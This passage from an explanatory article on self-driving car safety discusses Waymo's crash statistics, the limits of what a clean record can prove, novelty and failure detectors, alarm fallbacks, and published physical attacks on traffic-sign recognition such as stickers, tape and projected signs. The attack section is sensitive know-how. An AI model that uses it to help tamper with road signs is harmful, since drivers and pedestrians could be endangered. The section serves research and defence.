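Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) describe the method in detail in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*. They used an earlier and smaller dataset of 56.7 million miles, which covers driverless trips up to the end of January 2025. They calculated Waymo's crash rate by dividing the crashes it reported under a federal order by the mileage it publishes. For the human rate, they used police-reported crashes and estimates of human mileage, matched by vehicle type, road type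 and area. They counted crashes whether or not the Waymo car was at fault.

Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes involving a suspected serious injury or worse (95 per cent confidence interval 39 to 99 per cent). The interval is wide because the estimate rests on very few crashes. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96 per cent lower (87 to 99 per cent). Kusano and colleagues divided crashes into 11 types and found none in which Waymo did significantly worse than people.

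The results call for caution because the researchers worked for Waymo and the company supplied the mileage, although anyone can examine the crash reports. The human rate for lesser injuries also has to include an estimate of unreported crashes, since many minor ones never reach the police. This matters less for serious crashes, which police usually record.

A harder objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, because the human figures include drunk and exhausted drivers, and old cars without automatic braking. *Do Autonomous Vehicles Outperform Latest-Generation Human-Driven Vehicles?* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues, 2024), a study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims against recent car models that have modern safety equipment. Waymo still had 86 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 90 per cent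 fewer for injury. This comparison accounts for the age of the cars but not for drunk driving. Whether it should exclude drunk drivers depends partly on its purpose. Someone deciding whether to replace ordinary traffic with robotaxis should count them, while a sober passenger choosing between a Waymo and their own car might not.

Philip Koopman, who studies autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that Waymo's mileage is too small to settle whether its cars cause fewer deaths. Crashes with injuries are much more common than fatal ones, so a company can have strong evidence about injuries but weak evidence about deaths. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

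The most important limitation of a crash rate for unseen situations is that it counts only crashes, and none of the 24 freeway entries ended in one. A car that drives at speed past a road crew and hits nobody lowers the crash rate, because it adds miles without adding a crash. The comparison by Kusano and colleagues also covered only ordinary streets, so it contains no evidence about freeways.

Even if every dangerous event did enter the statistics, an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose situation k makes up a share w_k of all miles, and the crash rate in that situation is r_k. The overall rate is then

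R = Σ w_k r_k.

If one mile in 100,000 involves a freeway closure, and driving through closures is 1,000 times as dangerous as average, closures account for only 1 per cent of all crashes. An 85 per cent reduction in crashes elsewhere would outweigh them. The company's average could therefore be accurate even if the DMV was right to take the cars off freeways. If a company starts freeway service in more cities, a larger share of its miles will be near freeway closures, and its old average will be a less reliable guide to its new risk.

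### How much a clean record can prove

Suppose a car has driven n miles without a particular kind of failure. If the chance of that failure is p on every mile, and the miles are independent of each other, the probability of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with the record, at 95 per cent confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5 per cent:

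(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, 3,000 miles without a failure puts the upper bound on the failure rate at one per 1,000 miles. The same calculation works for encounters. If Waymo's cars passed 3,000 freeway closures without entering one, the upper bound on the chance of entering a closure would be 0.1 per cent, and a fleet that passes 3,000 closures a month could still enter about three.

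In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to road deaths. The American rate was then about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. For 95 per cent confidence that its death rate is no higher, an automated fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death (3 divided by 1.09, times 100 million). A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 mph, would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

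That is the easiest case, because it assumes no deaths. The relative margin of error for a count of k rare events is about 1.96/√k, so if deaths do occur, estimating the rate to within 20 per cent either way requires about 96 of them. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot establish the safety of these cars before the public uses them, and that developers also need other methods.

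At the pace Kalra and Paddock assumed, Waymo's 4,488 cars would cover 275 million miles in just over three months, though real robotaxis spend some of their time charging and waiting. Waymo has driven ample miles to judge its injury rate, since injuries were about 70 times as common as deaths in the figures Kalra and Paddock used, but still too few to judge its death rate. Even if its cars drove 200 million miles without a death, the upper bound on their death rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles, which is above the human rate of 1.09. Human drivers would have about an 11 per cent chance of driving that far without a death.

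The assumptions behind the rule of three matter more than the exact mileage, and Waymo's recalls include an example of each one failing. The first assumption is that p stays the same. Waymo's cars had had a feature for getting out of the way of buses for some time, but the fault appeared only with the August 2025 release. A clean record from before that release therefore didn't measure p for the new version. Developers update their software constantly, so they can't just add up the miles of every version. Discarding all the old miles would be too strict, because most of a car's behaviour survives an update, but there is no agreed way to weight them.

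The second assumption is that the miles are independent. Of the 24 freeway entries, 15 fell on three days: five in Phoenix on 19 April, seven in the Bay Area on 18 May and three on 9 November. Waymo's cars run largely the same software, so if one car misreads a road layout, the next probably will too. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, that doesn't usually cause the driver behind to misread it.

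This weakens the evidence from a clean record. Suppose the 3,000 successful passes took place at only 100 closures, with 30 cars at each. If all the cars at a given closure behave alike, there are only 100 independent observations, and the upper bound rises from 0.1 to 3 per cent. The right bound is somewhere between the two, since cars reach the same cones in different traffic and light. Counting distinct sites as well as miles would give a much better idea of how well the system handles new sites.

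### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

The rule of three needs someone to name the failure in advance. It can put a limit on the rate of entering closed lanes, but only once a person has thought of closed lanes as something to count. A method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, and credited to Alan Turing, estimates the total chance of everything not yet on the list. Take N observations and sort them into types. If N₁ of those types have appeared exactly once, then

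P(the next observation is of a new type) ≈ N₁ / N.

An observation removed at random from the N would have been new compared with the others only if it was the sole example of its type. N₁ of the observations are sole examples, so this has probability N₁/N. The next observation should be in roughly the same position as the removed one, so its chance of being a new type is also about N₁/N. More exactly, if type i has probability p_i, the expected value of N₁/N is Σ p_i(1 − p_i)ᴺ⁻¹, which is the expected chance of meeting a new type after N − 1 observations.

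A hypothetical fleet logs 500 unusual situations in 20 days. Of these, 480 belong to types seen at least twice, such as animals on the road or police directing traffic, and the other 20 are each the only one of their type. The estimated chance that the next unusual situation is of a new type is 20/500, or 4 per cent. At 25 unusual situations a day, the fleet should meet about one new type a day at first. Making the fleet five times larger on the same roads would raise this to about five a day at first. The rate then falls as more types are logged, but slowly if there are a great many rare types, as seems to be the case in driving.

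The estimate counts all new types of situation, and most of them will be harmless. To estimate the danger, the company would need to know how often its cars respond badly to a new type. If that happened in one case out of 50, the fleet in the example would make a new kind of serious mistake about every 50 days. A company could measure that fraction by checking how its cars handled each new type the first time they met it, before any engineer had worked on a fix.

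If the two recalls concerning freeway lanes count as one type, Waymo's five recalls in the table cover four types of failure. Three of those types (school buses, flooding and manual traffic control) have appeared only once, so the same calculation gives an estimated chance of 3/5, or 60 per cent, that the next recall will concern a new type. Five observations are far too few for a reliable estimate, and Waymo's recalls are hardly a random sample. Still, a high figure is plausible. If most of the recalls had repeated earlier ones, there would be more reason to think that the list of faults was nearly complete.

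The estimate also depends on how finely the types are divided. If the ramp signs in Phoenix and the cones in the Bay Area count as different types of failure, the June recall alone contains two. If reviewers also separate day from night and rain from dry weather, almost every event becomes the only one of its kind and the estimate approaches 100 per cent. A useful division would group situations that call for the same response and that the system handles in the same way, but engineers often discover which situations those are only after a failure. Moving to a new city is a further problem, because the estimate is valid only if the next observation comes from the same mixture of situations as the earlier ones.

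Finally, an unusual situation can be counted only if it is logged. When cars missed the ramp-closure signs in Phoenix, their software detected nothing unusual to record, so Waymo had to find out another way, such as through fleet monitoring, a complaint or the police. If the log contains only what the cars flag as unusual, both N₁ and N omit cases in which a car misclassifies a new situation as ordinary. The car is least likely to slow down or ask for help in those cases.

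## Detecting that a situation is new

A car can slow down or request help in a new situation only if some part of its software detects that it is new. Developers can build this check into the planner or add a separate detector that scores each camera image for novelty.

### Several networks and a pessimistic planner

Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, put the check inside the planner. Their method, robust imitative planning, trains several networks on random resamples of the same expert recordings. For a scene x and a candidate path y, network k outputs log q_k(y | x), the logarithm of the probability density it assigns to an expert driving that path. In familiar scenes the networks have fitted similar examples, so their scores tend to be close. In unfamiliar scenes the training data do little to hold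 the scores together. The variance across networks therefore serves as a novelty signal:

u(y) = Var_k [log q_k(y | x)].

The planner then picks the path whose worst score is best:

y* = arg max_y min_k log q_k(y | x).

The full version adds a term for ending near the destination. Suppose three networks that never trained on a roundabout score two paths at one:

| Path | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Average | Worst | Variance |
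|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the island | −1 | −1 | −10 | −4 | −10 | 18 |
| Round the island | −4 | −5 | −6 | −5 | −6 | 0.67 |

Using network 1's score alone, or the average of the three networks' scores, would send the car over the island. The worst-score rule sends it around, because network 3 gives the path over the island a density about 8,000 times lower than the other two networks do (e⁹ ≈ 8,100). Since one low score is enough to rule out a path, a single badly trained network could also rule out good paths.

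Filos and colleagues trained their planners in one CARLA town and tested them on road layouts that the town lacks, and in busy traffic. These are the success rates:

| Planner | Odd-angled turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 74% | 70% | 20% | 47% |
| Several networks, best score | 69% | 75% | 6% | 51% |
| Several networks, average score | 84% | 98% | 38% | 65% |
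| Several networks, worst score | 87% | 88% | 42% | 63% |

Having several networks did not help by itself. When the planner relied on whichever network gave a path the highest score, it did worse on roundabouts than a single network. The last two rows differ too little to rank, given standard errors of up to 23 points. Even the best version failed on more than half of the roundabout runs.

Filos and colleagues also found that the variance was useful for detecting a coming crash, whereas the score of a single network was not. For each method, they collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash and looked at the uncertainty four seconds earlier.

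In an adaptive version, an expert supplies a path when u(y*) exceeds a threshold. The car drives that path, and the networks update on the new example. DAgger, by contrast, needs an expert label for every state the learner visits. The adaptive version's success on the hardest tasks rose with the number of demonstrations, but the expert in these tests was CARLA's autopilot, which is always available and supplies a path immediately. Filos and colleagues warn that updating on new examples can erase older skills.

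The alarm depends only on the path the planner chooses. In the roundabout example, that path has a variance of 0.67, so a threshold of 5 would not trigger a request for help, even though the scene is new. That is reasonable if the path is good. But networks that share training data can also share a mistake, such as relying on cones to recognise a construction site.

### Four ways to score an image

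Most novelty detectors ignore the planned path and compute one number from the image or from a network's response to it. The oldest kind uses the network's own confidence. A network that sorts objects into types produces a number z_i for each type, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

The detector flags the image if the largest probability p_i is low. However, the probabilities must add up to 1 over the object types the network has. A network with only "car", "pedestrian" and "cyclist" must divide the probability among those three even when the image shows a kangaroo. It can give most of the probability to one type, and the detector then misses the kangaroo. *Unseen Data Detection using Routing Entropy in Mixture of Experts* (2025) describes this overconfidence as the main limitation of detectors that rely on a model's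 final output.

Softmax also discards information, since it depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12, 7 and 6 give the first type a probability of 99.1 per cent, and so do logits of 6, 1 and 0. The energy score keeps their overall size:

E = −log Σ_j exp(z_j).

The score is −12.0 in the first case and −6.0 in the second, and the higher value suggests a less familiar input. This works only if unfamiliar objects produce smaller logits, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

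Distance-based detectors use the network's internal features f instead of its final output. One common choice is the Mahalanobis distance from the average training features μ,

d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features. The matrix scales each deviation by how much that feature normally varies. If the features are uncorrelated, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to d² when the feature's standard deviation is 1, but only 0.25 when it is 10. Other versions measure the distance to the nearest training examples, or fit a probability density to the features and flag images where the density is low. All of them fail if the features leave out whatever is new about the scene.

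Reconstruction-based detectors train a network to compress an image x and rebuild it as x̂, then use the error ‖x − x̂‖² as the novelty score. This assumes the network can rebuild only the kinds of image it trained on. But the error also depends on how complicated the image is, so a smooth bank of fog may be easier to rebuild than a familiar tree in full leaf.

### How the detectors compare on driving images

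*A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine detectors on simulated and real driving images. The researchers generated the unfamiliar images automatically, using three weather effects and four adversarial attacks. Distance-based detectors did best overall, followed closely by density-based ones. Detectors based on reconstruction or on generative adversarial networks (image generators trained against a network that detects fakes) were less consistent. The benchmark only tests changes in how an image looks, so it doesn't show how well the detectors would detect a new object or road layout. An attacker who knew about the detector would also be a harder test than a fixed set of attacks.

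Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025) tested new objects in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*. They passed the training images of Cityscapes, a standard set of street scenes, through large pretrained vision networks and fitted a probability density to the resulting features. Their best version used the network Grounding DINO. The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher novelty score than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images that their monitor missed when its threshold let 95 per cent of familiar ones pass.

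| Unfamiliar images | Energy | Nearest neighbours | GradNorm | New monitor | Missed by new monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real obstacles on the road | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 16% |
| Artificial objects added to street scenes | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 2% |
| Artificial dense fog | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0% |
| Artificial rain | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 2% |

GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, detected fog and rain but did no better than chance on the added objects. The energy score performed at chance level in every test.

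A detector's features probably matter more than its formula, which may explain why nearest neighbours did poorly here while distance-based detectors did well in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. Keser and colleagues computed the nearest-neighbour score from a segmentation network (one that labels every pixel) trained only on Cityscapes. When they used features from CLIP, a network pretrained on images and their captions, a plain average of similarities to the training images reached 0.94 on the real obstacles. Replacing Grounding DINO with the same type of network trained on ImageNet, an ordinary photo collection, raised the share of missed obstacles from 16 to 44 per cent.

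The new monitor was weaker when the change was slight or natural. It missed 36 per cent of images with light artificial fog and 35 per cent of those with real rain, though only 4 per cent of those with real snow. The results for objects may also somewhat overstate its performance. The real obstacles come from a separate dataset, so the monitor may have responded partly to other differences between the recordings, and inserting the artificial objects may have left traces of editing.

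### New scenes without errors, and errors without novelty

Even a perfect novelty detector would not reliably find a network's errors, because a network can be wrong on some inputs from its training distribution and right on some from outside it. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) therefore distinguishes a model's scope, meaning the inputs on which it is correct, from the set of inputs that come from the training distribution.

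One of their networks, which sorts small pictures of animals and vehicles, was right on 93.7 per cent of normal test pictures and 80.4 per cent of moderately brightened ones. Given 1,000 of each, a perfect novelty detector would flag every brightened picture and no normal ones. Of its 1,000 alarms, 804 would be needless, because the network classifies those pictures correctly. The detector would also miss 63 of the network's 259 errors, about a quarter, because they occur on normal pictures.

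Guérin and colleagues tested two types of network on 27 collections of unfamiliar images and found that perfect novelty detection usually left some errors undetected. It did best when the unfamiliar images showed types of object that the network had no label for, because any label the network gave them was wrong. Even then, it typically missed more than 7 per cent of all errors, because the network also made errors on familiar types.

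The evidence from driving is similar. Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026), in *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, tried to predict when VAD, the planner that fared badly with a false speed reading, would plan poorly on nuScenes. They counted a frame as a failure if the planned path strayed more than 2 metres on average from the human driver's or introduced a collision. Novelty scores from the camera features and from VAD's internal top-down map had AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.53, about the same as chance. The test frames came from the same dataset as the training frames, so most errors probably had little to do with novelty. Novelty scores predicted errors better in a second network, which draws lane maps, with an AUROC of up to 0.73.

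Harmless novelty, such as the pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, can also set off needless alarms on the road. Keser and colleagues measured how much rejecting novel images improves accuracy. They took segmentation networks trained on Cityscapes, tested them on images of Indian roads, and kept only the quarter of the images most similar to the training data. One network's accuracy score rose from 43.6 to 49.4 out of 100. Novelty did track errors in this test, but the gain was small for discarding three quarters of the images.

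### What a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent means

At 10 frames a second, a car processes 36,000 frames an hour, so a detector that wrongly flags only 1 per cent of ordinary frames would raise 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. A remote worker who spent ten seconds on each would be fully occupied by a single car. At the setting Keser and colleagues used, which flags 5 per cent of familiar images, there would be 1,800 false alarms an hour. Reducing this to one an hour would require a false-alarm rate of 1 in 36,000, or about 0.003 per cent.

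This problem is worse when danger is rare. Suppose one frame in 10,000 shows a dangerous new situation and the detector catches 95 per cent of those frames. The detector then raises about 3.4 correct alarms and 360 false ones an hour, so fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is correct. Even catching every dangerous frame would add only 0.2 correct alarms an hour.

Consecutive frames look alike, so false alarms tend to come in runs, and each run counts as one interruption. If each run lasts three seconds, 360 flagged frames amount to 12 interruptions an hour. That is more tolerable than 360, but still far too many if each one stops the car.

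### Adding up evidence over time

Waiting for several flagged frames in a row filters out brief false alarms, but not those that last as long as a harmless object stays in view. If false alarms were independent, three in a row would have a probability of 0.01³, or one in a million, and would happen about once in 28 hours. The delay would be only a fifth of a second. But if each false alarm gives the next frame a 90 per cent chance of being flagged too, the probability rises to 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81 per cent, and the car still meets the condition 292 times an hour.

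Guo and Su (2026), in *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees*, use a more careful method, the cumulative sum. Their monitor tracks how wrong the car's predictions of other vehicles' paths turn out to be. It divides the errors into blocks, measures how far the pattern in block k departs from the pattern in normal driving, D_k, and updates a running total:

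W_k = max(0, W_{k−1} + D_k − ζ).

The alarm sounds when W exceeds a threshold b. The allowance ζ is about the size of a normal departure, so ordinary fluctuations cancel out and W keeps falling back towards zero. With ζ = 0.05 and b = 0.3, a lasting departure of 0.15 adds 0.10 to W per block and sets off the alarm at the fourth block.

Raising b makes the alarm slower but false alarms rarer. Guo and Su prove an upper limit on the average delay that grows in proportion to b, while the average time between false alarms grows at least exponentially with b, so each fixed increase in delay can multiply the time between false alarms. They tested the monitor on three sets of real recordings in which they had shifted vehicles' paths by about half a metre, enough to raise the prediction error by about 150 per cent. AUROC ranged from 0.84 in dense Beijing traffic to 0.93 on American highways, compared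 with 0.58 to 0.74 for detectors that judged one moment at a time.

The method assumes that the change lasts, as snow on the road does. But a child who steps out between parked cars may leave the car only a second to react. The method also needs to observe where the other vehicles went, so it can't fully score a three-second prediction until three seconds have passed. The results compare detectors at equal false-alarm times without stating the unit, so they rank the detectors but don't show how often a real car would raise an alarm.

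### Choosing the threshold

A developer can set the threshold by running the detector on n ordinary frames not used to train it, sorting the scores from lowest to highest, and using the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If the next ordinary frame comes from the same mixture as those n frames, its score has at most an α chance of exceeding the threshold, no matter which detector is used.

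For one false alarm an hour, α is 1/36,000, so n must be at least 35,999. One hour of video has about that many frames, but they are far from independent. If scenes take about ten seconds to change, recording 36,000 separate scenes takes 100 hours. The guarantee no longer holds when the mix of driving conditions changes, so a threshold set on dry days in Phoenix may produce many alarms on the first rainy night. The guarantee also limits only false alarms, so a detector can satisfy it while missing every real danger.

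Filos and colleagues propose instead calibrating the alarm by fixing the share of failures it may miss. This is closer to what safety requires, but it needs examples of failures. A developer can get them by crashing the car 50 times in a simulator.

### Predicting failure instead of novelty

A developer who mainly wants to catch errors can train a monitor on them directly. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch did this in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (2026) for an object detector that sometimes misses people. They labelled each training image by whether the detector had found everyone in it, then trained a monitor to predict that label by comparing the detector's internal features with those of a general vision network. On ordinary photographs, the monitor's AUROC was 0.93, while three novelty detectors scored between 0.53 and 0.54.

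Rejecting images with the monitor raised the share of people found in the remaining images from 64 to 85 per cent. The gain was much smaller on pictures unlike the training photographs: from 66 to 71 per cent in bad weather, and from 29 to 34 per cent on average over six kinds of unfamiliar picture, including cartoons and tattoos. Novelty detectors were also more competitive on such pictures, and two of them did better than the monitor on sketches. A driving policy may need a failure predictor most in unseen situations, but the predictor is least reliable there because it relies on future failures resembling the ones in its training data.

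The best-performing driving monitor in the work of Advani and colleagues uses the car's own motion, the navigation command and the planned path, without any view of the road. It predicted VAD's failures with an AUROC of 0.90. Rejecting the fifth of frames with the highest predicted risk lowered the failure rate from 31 per cent to 17 per cent in the remaining frames. Adding VAD's internal planning features brought no clear improvement.

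This is less impressive than it sounds, because "failures" occur in almost a third of frames, so most of them can't be emergencies. Many of these plans differ from the human's mainly in speed or timing. The AUROC fell to 0.70 for plans that would pass within a metre of another road user. It was 0.92 for plans whose final heading differed from the human driver's by more than 10 degrees, but the navigation command alone reached 0.80, because such errors mostly happen in turns. On strongly curved paths, none of the monitors did much better than chance at telling good turns from bad ones. The tests were also open-loop, so they don't show whether an alarm would have come in time to prevent anything.

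A monitor doesn't need recorded failures if it checks whether the policy is consistent. *MarMot Metamorphic Runtime Monitoring of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses relations that should hold between several inputs and their outputs. For example, mirroring the image of an empty, straight road should mirror the steering command. If it doesn't, at least one of the two commands is wrong. This check assumes that the relation is valid, and the mirroring relation isn't valid where it matters which side of the road the car drives on. The check can also miss consistent errors, such as steering into an obstacle in both the original and mirrored images.

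### After the alarm

An alarm makes the car safer only if the car then does something better than carrying on. The mildest fallback is to slow down and leave a longer gap. The car can also switch to a simpler planner, stop in its lane, pull over, or ask a person. For their monitor, Zimmermann and colleagues mention asking a human operator and performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, which brings the car to the safest state it can reach, often a stop at the roadside.

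Stopping is safe in front of a flooded road, but on a freeway the stationary car becomes an obstacle. A driver approaching at 105 km/h needs about 115 metres to stop, assuming 1.5 seconds to react and braking at 6 m/s². A car that stops on a level crossing, in the path of an ambulance or among a road crew also creates a new danger. The safety guard on TFv6 had a similar problem in simulation when the policy steered into the oncoming lane. Pulling over avoids some of these dangers, but the car has to find a safe gap and a clear roadside with the same sensors and software that may have caused the alarm.

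How drastic the fallback should be depends on how often the alarm is right. Let p be the probability that an alarm is correct, H the harm that the fallback prevents when it is, and C the harm that it causes when it isn't. The fallback is worthwhile on average if

pH > (1 − p)C.

In the earlier example p was just under 1 per cent, so C has to be less than about 1/105 of H. Easing off the accelerator could meet that condition, but an emergency stop in fast traffic probably wouldn't. A car can therefore use two thresholds, slowing slightly at a low score and stopping only when the score is high or the evidence has built up over several seconds. An operator can also handle some dangers without an alarm by keeping its cars away from them, as Waymo did with roads at risk of flooding.

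Remote assistance is too slow for emergencies. Filos and colleagues measured their warning signal four seconds before a crash, when a car travelling at 50 km/h is 56 metres away. The car can brake to a stop in about 20 metres, long before a remote worker has looked at the video and understood the scene. The worker can be more useful once the car has stopped, for instance by confirming that a lane is closed or suggesting a way round a blockage. This requires a working data connection and cameras that show what the worker needs to see.

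Remote help also depends on a worker being free. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each request takes two minutes, about 33 workers are busy on average. A staff of 40 could handle this if the requests were spread evenly, but cars that run the same software will tend to ask at the same time. If a power cut turned off the traffic lights across a city and all 1,000 cars stopped to ask for help, the last one would wait 50 minutes for an answer, possibly in the middle of a junction.

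## Altered traffic signs, from the laboratory to commercial cars

A stop sign with a few stickers on it differs little from an ordinary one, so a novelty detector may well not flag it. The stickers can still change how a network classifies the sign. Since 2017, researchers have tested such signs on networks they built themselves and then on commercial cars, with very different results.

A hiding attack makes the car miss a sign. An appearing attack makes it register a sign that isn't there, for instance because of a picture on a billboard. A misclassification attack makes it mistake one sign for another.

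### The stickered stop sign

The standard example is a misclassification attack by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, and a neural network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign. The attack worked in photographs from all 15 combinations of distance and angle they tested, between 5 and 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away. It also worked in 84.8 per cent of the frames sampled from video taken with a smartphone mounted on a car moving at up to 20 mph.

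The car carried the phone, but its own systems played no part. Eykholt and colleagues had built the network themselves, so they knew all of its parameters. They also cropped each image to the sign by hand before giving it to the network. When they cropped less precisely, the share of images read as a 45 mph limit fell to 70 per cent on average, but the network still misclassified 90 per cent of the images.

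The cropping matters because a car has to find a sign before it can classify it. A classifier, like the network in this experiment, labels a picture that is almost all sign, while a detector searches a whole street scene for objects and then labels them. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) reports that two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, found the altered signs in the same images and videos about as well as clean ones. A detector rarely frames a sign the same way twice, so a pattern has to work at many sizes and positions within the frame. Lu and colleagues saw no evidence that anyone could make such a pattern.

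Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, made new stickers that caused YOLO to miss a stop sign in 85 per cent of frames indoors and 63.5 per cent outdoors. A poster covering the whole sign caused YOLO to miss it in 72.5 per cent of outdoor frames. The same poster caused Faster R-CNN, for which it was not designed, to miss the sign in 40.2 per cent of outdoor frames. The researchers left tests on real autonomous vehicles to future work.

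### First tests on production cars

Researchers usually have to attack commercial cars as black boxes, using signs designed on a research network. In *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) tried this at a closed test range in Israel. About 40 per cent of their printed speed-limit signs fooled the car's sign reader, and those signs did so on almost every lap. But the researchers had started with about 1,500 designs and printed only a small selection that had already fooled a second research network. Some signs froze the sign reader for about a minute, and the researchers counted these as successes too.

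In 2020, the security company McAfee reported a much simpler alteration. A short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign made the camera in a 2016 Tesla read 85, and the car began to speed up, according to The Register (2020). The figure in the headline of MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020) is the difference between the actual limit and the misread one. Mobileye, which supplied the camera's chip, replied that autonomous vehicles would also use other data such as crowd-sourced maps, Fortune (2020) reported. A map that gives the street's limit as 35 would show that a reading of 85 is wrong, but maps are less help with temporary signs at roadworks.

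Two further tests covered the other kinds of attack. *Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) reports that a commercial driver-assistance unit issued a false notice about a sign projected from a drone. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) reports a hiding attack that worked on a new car of an undisclosed model. Each test involved a single product, so nobody knew how common the weakness was.

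### Ninety drives past altered signs

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of hiding attacks on commercial cars, described in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They presented the work at a security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four of these five models, all from 2023 or 2024: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They did not disclose which one they left out.

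One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which makes five pairings of car and sign. For each pairing, Wang and colleagues tried three published attacks: the 2018 one by Eykholt and colleagues, a 2019 one by Zhao and colleagues, and the one from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles*. They prepared two versions of each attack, each using a different research network, and drove past the sign three times for each of the 30 combinations. They ran the tests on the roof of a car park, on sunny afternoons, at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it.

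| Attack | Success on unfamiliar research networks, original paper | Stop sign, car 1 | Stop sign, car 2 | 25 mph sign, cars 2, 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 18.9% | 0 of 6 drives | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| 2019 | 46.1% | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
| 2022 | 89.8% | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 18 |

In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed on all three drives. In the other two it succeeded on all three, both times by hiding the stop sign from car 2. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers. These averages aren't strictly comparable, because the published figures are mostly for individual video frames, while Wang and colleagues scored whole drives. Still, success on research networks is evidently a poor guide to what will happen with a particular car. The attack with the best published figure never worked, while one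 version of the attack with the worst figure worked every time on car 2.

Three drives per combination is very few. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, an attack that fails all three times could still have a true success rate of up to 63 per cent, and one that succeeds all three times could have a rate as low as 37 per cent. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because the original researchers had not released their code. Poor copies are a less likely explanation for the failures, though, because the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals or better on research networks.

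Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign-reading systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is too generous because it counts every car sold by all five brands, including one they didn't test, and a brand's other models may use different systems. The announcement by UC Irvine (2025), the lead researchers' university, also claimed more than the experiment showed. It described signs appearing out of nowhere to some autonomous vehicles, but the researchers tested only attacks that hide signs on cars, and those were ordinary cars with driver assistance.

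### What changes when a car remembers signs

Wang and colleagues think memory explains much of the gap. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one or three seconds, removed it, waited up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Every time, Cars 2, 3 and 4 behaved as if the sign were still there. Ordinary object tracking drops an object after about three seconds at most, but these cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. The design is sensible because a car still has to stop if a lorry blocks its view of a stop sign just before the junction.

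With this kind of memory, a hiding attack has to work at every moment when the car could detect the sign, because a single detection is enough for the car to remember it. An appearing attack has to work only once. Suppose there are n such moments, the attack succeeds at each with probability p, and the moments are independent. Then

P(hiding succeeds) = pⁿ

P(appearing succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Moments (n) | Hiding, p = 0.9 | Appearing, p = 0.1 | Hiding, p = 0.5 | Appearing, p = 0.5 |
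|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 81% | 19% | 25% | 75% |
| 5 | 59% | 41% | 3% | 97% |
| 20 | 12% | 88% | Under 0.001% | Over 99.999% |

A hiding attack must work at every moment, so over 20 moments it usually fails even if it has a 90% chance of working at each one. An appearing attack needs to work only once, so over the same 20 moments it usually succeeds even if its chance at each one is only 10%. At equal p, an appearing attack is always at least as likely to succeed as a hiding attack, because an attack that works at every moment has also worked at least once.

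The average success rate per frame, which most of the earlier papers report, can therefore mislead. If an attack never works on the first half of the approach and always works on the second, its average is 50 per cent. A hiding attack with this pattern would fail every time, because the car would have remembered the sign from the first half, while an appearing attack would succeed every time.

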